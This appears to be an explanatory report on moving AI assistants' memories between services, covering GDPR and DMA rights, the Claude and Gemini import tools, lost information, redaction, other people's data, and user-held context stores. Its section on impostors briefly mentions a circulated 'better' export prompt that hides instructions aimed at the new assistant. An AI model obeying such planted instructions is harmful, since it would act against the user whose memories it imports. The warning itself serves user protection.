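Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Clara, the ChatGPT user in Lyon, ask a company for the personal data she provided, in a structured format that software can read. She can also have the company send the data directly to a rival where technically feasible. The right applies to data that the company processes automatically, with her consent or under a contract with her.

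EU regulators interpret data "provided" by a user broadly, to include observed data, such as a record of what the user clicked, but generally not inferences. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), an unsigned blog post, points out that a chatbot's output therefore often falls outside the right to data portability.

The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) also excludes derived data from what AI companies should have to hand over. Apple, Google and Meta support the initiative, a non-profit, and would benefit from a narrow rule. A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that an inference depends partly on the company's own software, and a rival could otherwise get the results for free. But inferences are the part of Clara's context that she can't retype.

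A memory summary mixes all of these kinds of data. Suppose ChatGPT has saved three notes about Clara.

| Note | Where it came from | Does the right to portability cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Partner is allergic to peanuts" | She typed it | Her message, yes; ChatGPT's note, perhaps |
| "Usually orders Thai food on Fridays" | A pattern across many chats | The chats, yes; the pattern, probably not |
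| "Seems anxious about going back to work" | A guess from her questions | Her questions, yes; the guess, no |

The last column applies the general rules, and no court appears to have ruled on an assistant's memory. Clara can get around the problem by using the GDPR's separate right of access, which covers all the personal data a company holds about her, including inferences. This right doesn't entitle her to a direct transfer or a format designed for reuse, but that matters less than it used to because an assistant can read ordinary text.

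Researchers have already used the right of access to study assistants. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), 80 ChatGPT users requested their own data and donated it to the researchers. The files showed when ChatGPT had saved a memory during a chat, so the researchers could find the message that prompted it.

The Digital Markets Act gives people a stronger right against gatekeepers. Google must offer Clara, or a company she authorises, free and continuous access to the data she provides or generates on a designated service. Another assistant could receive her Google searches as she makes them, whereas a one-time file would soon be out of date. But Gemini isn't a designated service, so this right doesn't clearly cover its notes about her. Even if the Commission designated Gemini, Google could argue that its software, rather than Clara's activity, generated the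 notes.

In the United States, these rights vary by state. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests under state privacy laws.

None of these rights requires the company Clara is joining to accept her data, so whether she can use it there depends on the import tools that companies choose to build.

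### Moving a memory by copy and paste

In March 2026, Anthropic and Google both launched tools that prompt a user's old assistant to list the information it has about them. The list can include inferences, so users may get more this way than Article 20 of the GDPR guarantees.

Suppose Ruth wants to move from ChatGPT to Claude. She first checks that memory is on in both products, as Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises. She then selects "Start import" in Claude's settings, copies a ready-made prompt and pastes it into ChatGPT.

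The prompt asks for every stored memory, with the date if available, and anything else ChatGPT has learned from past chats. The list should cover her instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects, the tools she uses, and corrections she has made. ChatGPT should keep her own words where possible, leave nothing out, and confirm at the end whether the list is complete.

Ruth pastes the answer into a text box in Claude and clicks "Add to memory". Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can review. The whole process takes less than a minute, according to Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over*. By comparison, a company normally has a month to answer a GDPR request.

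Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that the feature is experimental and doesn't always succeed. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may also drop unrelated personal details. If Ruth mostly talked to ChatGPT about her family, she might have to add many of those details herself.

Google's memory import works in almost the same way. Ruth copies a prompt from Gemini's settings, pastes it into her old assistant, pastes the answer into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". Android Authority notes that Google's tool doesn't connect to rival services, so users have to move the data by hand.

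Google also accepts complete chat histories. Ruth can request an export in ChatGPT's or Claude's settings, then upload the ZIP file to Gemini. Each file can be up to 5 GB, and the import may take a day. She can then search her old conversations and continue them. Google's launch post, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), gives the example of someone who once compared hotels in Barcelona. Gemini could use that chat to plan a trip around the neighbourhood the person chose, a detail that a list of memories might leave out.

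According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import tools aren't available to work, school or supervised accounts, people under 18, or anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The UK exclusion seems out of date, because Google has since announced the tools there. Clara still can't use them, even though her legal right to portability is stronger than Ruth's. The rollout across the Arab world started one day after the first launch, according to Google's *Make the switch* (2026), so the delay in Europe probably isn't technical.

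### What an import leaves behind

Google's launch demo shows an imported text called "User Onboarding Memory Log". Gaertner points out that such a log contains more of a system's interpretations than of the person's own words. If ChatGPT has wrongly noted that Ruth is moving to Columbus, the error will be imported too, and the new assistant can't check it against the original chat. Ruth can correct it when she reviews the entries, if she notices it.

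The prompt's completeness check is also weak because it relies on the same model that may have left something out. A user could compare the model's answer with the memory page in the old assistant's settings, but that page may be incomplete too.

Information can disappear at every step. Suppose ChatGPT's notes contain 70% of the useful facts in Ruth's chats, its answer to the prompt includes 90% of those notes, and Claude saves 80% of what it receives. Claude then ends up with about 50% of the facts (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, and no one seems to have published real ones. ChatGPT could still find the 30% missing from its notes by searching old chats, but Claude wouldn't have those chats.

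A full chat file avoids the first two losses but has problems of its own.

| | Memory text | Full chat file |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Notes the old assistant wrote | The user's messages and the assistant's replies |
| Accepted by | Claude and Gemini | Gemini and Meta AI |
| What may be missing | Anything the old assistant didn't note or write out | Conclusions it drew outside the chats |
| Easy to check before moving? | Yes, it may be only a few pages | No, it can contain years of conversations |

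Neither method moves the user's connected accounts, so Ruth would have to link her email again. Any fine-tuning would stay behind as well.

An import also copies Ruth's chats and memories without removing them from ChatGPT, so two companies hold them until she deletes the originals. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. If Ruth has already connected Gmail, Google now has her ChatGPT history as well as her email. The tool makes it easier for her to switch, but it also gives one company more of her context.

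### Easier to arrive than to leave

Most major chatbots let people download their conversations, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026). Google and Meta also accept chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a memory summary. The paper doesn't list OpenAI as accepting either, although a ChatGPT user can paste in old notes and ask it to remember them.

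Companies have put more work into helping users import their context than into helping them export it. Anthropic provides a dedicated button and a carefully written prompt for importing memories into Claude, but to export them, users copy them from the settings page or ask Claude to write them out. Google's launch post explains how to move to Gemini but not how to leave, though users can download their Gemini activity through Google Takeout, the company's general export service.

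The imbalance makes commercial sense, since a company may gain users by letting them import their context and lose users by giving them a good way to export it. As the market leader, OpenAI has the most users to lose, which could explain why it has been slower to offer an import tool.

In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative welcomes the new memory transfers but says the direct transfers envisaged by Article 20 are mostly unfinished. It worries that companies will go back to using people's data to lock them in. The initiative is also developing a common format for AI conversations, according to its *AI & Data Portability*. Without one, every developer has to write software to read each rival's files and update it whenever a rival changes its format.

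### Choosing what to take

Ruth may want a new assistant to know about her work but not about a health scare. She can edit a memory text before pasting it, but few people will read through a thousand old chats. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, released a free tool called Selective Memory in 2026 to help with this.

The tool reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and looks for words and patterns that suggest a sensitive subject, such as health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and the tool produces a clean file for the new service. The tool runs on the user's computer, so CDT never receives the chats.

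Simple rules for detecting sensitive information will miss some of it. A search for medical terms would find "biopsy" but might not find "the thing the doctor saw on Tuesday". Tech and Social Cohesion adds that how dangerous a disclosure is depends on where someone lives. In Goma or Aleppo, a chat that reveals a person's ethnicity or attendance at a protest could be riskier than one about their bank account. A downloaded archive can also put its owner at risk if someone searches their phone at a checkpoint.

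Selective Memory requires users to install Python, a programming language, and to review conversations one at a time, so it isn't yet practical for most people. CDT presents it as a demonstration meant to encourage AI companies to build the same choices into their own tools.

### Other people's data and impostors

Ruth can decide what to reveal about herself, but her chats also describe her brother's debts and a friend's divorce. Under the GDPR, moving data mustn't harm the rights of others. A company can't easily apply this rule to a chat history, because it would have to find every passage about someone else and judge whether moving it could hurt them. Removing all those passages would protect those people but leave Ruth's assistant unable to help with her family.

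This went badly at Facebook, where about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that also collected data about their friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people. The friends hadn't consented, and the company that received the data wasn't honest about how it would use it. An assistant's import tool involves far fewer people per user, but it can reveal much more about each.

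Easy transfers also help thieves. Someone who finds Ruth's laptop unlocked could paste Anthropic's prompt into ChatGPT and get a summary of what it remembers about her in a minute. A full Claude export is a little safer, because the download link goes to the email address on the account. A fraudster could also build a fake import page to collect the memories people paste in, or circulate a "better" export prompt that hides instructions to the new assistant in the text.

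*The path forward for AI personal data portability* (Data Transfer Initiative, 2025) lists five principles for AI portability, one of which is checking the other company's security. Such checks make sense for direct transfers, but a company that vets its rivals has a reason to be too strict. The initiative proposes a shared trust registry, which would let a company pass one set of checks and then receive data from many services. A registry would not stop users from copying their assistant's memories into a fraudulent website themselves.

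### Do people use portability, and does it work?

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published how many people have used its import tool, or whether those who did were more likely to stay. Market shares don't show whether the tools have had a large effect, because other changes could also have affected them. Claude's share grew while its models were also improving, and Gemini lost share from May to October although Google's tool had been available in many countries since March.

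Studies of Article 20 of the GDPR mostly describe how companies respond to requests, not whether people switch. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these studies. In one, Wong and Henderson sent 230 requests to a wide range of organisations. They received files in many formats, some of which didn't meet the GDPR's requirements, and found that some organisations confused portability with other rights.

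Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services in 2021, including the 100 most visited websites in the EU. The most popular services let people export more data than smaller ones did, and offered more ways to import it. The researchers suggested that leading companies allowed this because there was no working system for direct transfers, so exports posed little competitive threat. Chat exports may pose a greater threat, because a rival's assistant can read almost any file.

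Many of the same obstacles remain. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists tools that are hard to use, services that can't read each other's data, and a lack of trust between the companies that would have to cooperate.

Phone numbers provide better evidence that portability can affect competition. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed carriers, and Brian Viard found that AT&T lowered its prices for toll-free service as a result. Portability could have a much smaller effect on competition between AI assistants, because an assistant's memory may work well only with the software that created it, while a phone number works equally well with any carrier.

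### Keeping context outside the assistant

Ruth could keep her context in one place and let several assistants consult it, instead of moving it each time she switches. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) warns that personal context could otherwise end up in companies' proprietary "cognitive layers". Its proposed Human Context Protocol, described on the project's page, would let people share parts of their memory according to an assistant's role and purpose. Ruth's tax assistant could see her income but not her medical history, and she would have to correct the note about Columbus only once.

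*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), a paper from the software company MacPaw, proposes a file format for this kind of store. A memory would be a set of plain files that Ruth can open in a text editor, keep on her own computer and use offline. An assistant would have to preserve any information it doesn't understand. If Claude recorded project deadlines in a way that Gemini couldn't use, the deadlines would still be there when she went back to Claude.

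Users can already move some of their context. Context-use, a free tool from the company Fabric, runs on the user's computer and turns ChatGPT conversations and Instagram stories into context for AI agents, according to the Data Transfer Initiative. The agents can use this material without logging in to the original accounts.

Fenwick and colleagues propose going further than today's portability rights by having people keep their data in a secure personal space they control. They argue that current law still mostly serves the companies that hold the data. One co-author has a commercial interest in the idea, having co-founded Prifina, a company that works on user-held data.

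These stores would depend on open protocols, which are shared technical rules for requesting and receiving context. MCP already lets assistants connect to outside memory services. In late 2025, such services could pass a short profile between assistants but generally couldn't reach the chat histories held by ChatGPT or Claude.

A third approach is to process data on the user's phone or computer, but models small enough to run on a phone are less capable. If an assistant sends difficult requests to a server, it has to send the relevant notes too.

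*Better AI Data Rights*, by Van Alstyne, Parker and colleagues, proposes an "in-situ" right, under which Ruth could let another company's assistant run inside the system that holds her history. Her data would stay where they are, so the rival could use context that is hard to export, and there would be no extra copy to steal. But the rival would depend on a competitor's computers.

| Approach | What the user gains | What the developer still controls |
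|---|---|---|
| Store the user controls | One set of notes to correct and share | Whether its assistant connects, and whether it saves new notes there |
| Open protocol | Several assistants can use the same notes | Which parts of the protocol to support, and what to keep in its own memory |
| Processing on the device | Less data leaves the phone | The model, its updates, and which requests go to a server |
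| In-situ access | A rival can use the full history without a copy | The speed and conditions under which the rival's software runs |

Saving new notes to the user's own store could be the hardest part. Suppose Ruth's store starts with 200 facts, and her assistant learns 10 more each month but saves them only in its own memory. After 20 months, half of her context is outside the store, and she is partly locked in again. Developers might argue that these notes are their own inferences, which portability law generally doesn't cover.

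A phone's owner would have little choice of assistant if only one could use the screen and other apps, even if she fully controlled her notes. The EU's decision on Android addresses this problem.

### Who keeps a memory accurate?

Someone has to keep Ruth's notes up to date, whoever stores them. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) models a market in which a platform turns people's conversations into memories and can license those memories to other companies. Copying a memory costs almost nothing, but keeping it accurate takes effort because the person it describes keeps changing. The user corrects mistakes and gives feedback, and the platform improves the software.

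In the simplest version, the quality of the memory in the next period is

(1 − δ)Q + k₁w₁ + k₂w₂

Q is the memory's current quality, and δ is the share of that quality lost as the memory goes out of date. The user's stake, w₁, is how much she gains from a more accurate memory, and k₁ is how productive her effort is. The platform's stake and productivity are w₂ and k₂.

Giving ownership to one side doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an improvement in the assistant's memory of Ruth is worth $10. For both sides to make the right amount of effort, Ruth and the platform would each have to receive the full $10, but there is only $10 to divide. In one benchmark case, whoever doesn't own the memory makes no effort. That case leaves out any direct benefit from using the memory, which is unrealistic for an assistant. Ruth would correct the note about Columbus without being paid because she wants better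 answers.

In the model, the platform also won't offer portability voluntarily, because making a memory easier to move brings in no extra revenue and gives users a better alternative to staying. If some users don't realise how much the platform is learning about them, the platform also gains from keeping them unaware, because users who do realise may withhold or distort information, which makes the memory less accurate.

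The most surprising result is that wider reuse can reduce the later supply of memory. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth's stake starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.4n if a share n of potential buyers uses her memory, because each company that uses it could also profile or manipulate her. She gets none of the licence fees. The platform earns n(1 − n), because it has to lower its price to attract more buyers. Both sides' effort is equally productive (k₁ = k₂ = 1).

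| Share of buyers using the memory | Ruth's stake | Platform's stake | New memory per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Wider use helps at first because the platform earns more and invests more. Beyond 30%, Ruth's falling effort outweighs that benefit. The platform would have no reason to go past 50%, where its revenue starts to fall, but competition or a portability rule could push use further.

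Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulated market with 36 combinations of settings. Where the predicted effect wasn't negligible, the prediction got the direction of the change right 86.4% of the time, but only 51% in the worst case. The simulation shows that the result doesn't depend on one convenient assumption about demand, but it contains no data from real users.

The result also fits a market in licensed memories better than ordinary switching. If Ruth moves her notes to one new assistant, only one more company can see them, rather than hundreds. She also has a good reason to keep them accurate, because she will use them herself.

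The most important assumption is that there is only one platform, but Anthropic and Google introduced import tools while competing for each other's users. Chen and colleagues leave open whether competition could replace a portability rule. Every company benefits from making its own users harder to move, so each has a reason to keep exports poor. Imports are currently easy and exports awkward, which suggests that competition solves only part of the problem.

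The model also assumes that harm to the user is a single number that money can make up for, and that more accurate memories do more harm. Inaccurate memories can also be harmful, which would give Ruth more reason to correct them. Everyone in the model knows where each memory came from, and each memory describes only one person. Chen and colleagues are least comfortable with this last assumption, because most real conversations involve other people and Ruth can't consent on her brother's behalf.

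They still favour requiring portability, but would combine it with payments to users based on how accurate a memory is and how widely companies use it. Their case would fail if users contributed almost nothing to keeping memories accurate, because wider reuse would then do little to reduce the supply of accurate memories. Leaving memories with the platforms could then be the efficient choice. OpenAI's background process may reduce how much users contribute, since it revises notes without asking them, but it still depends on what people choose to tell ChatGPT.
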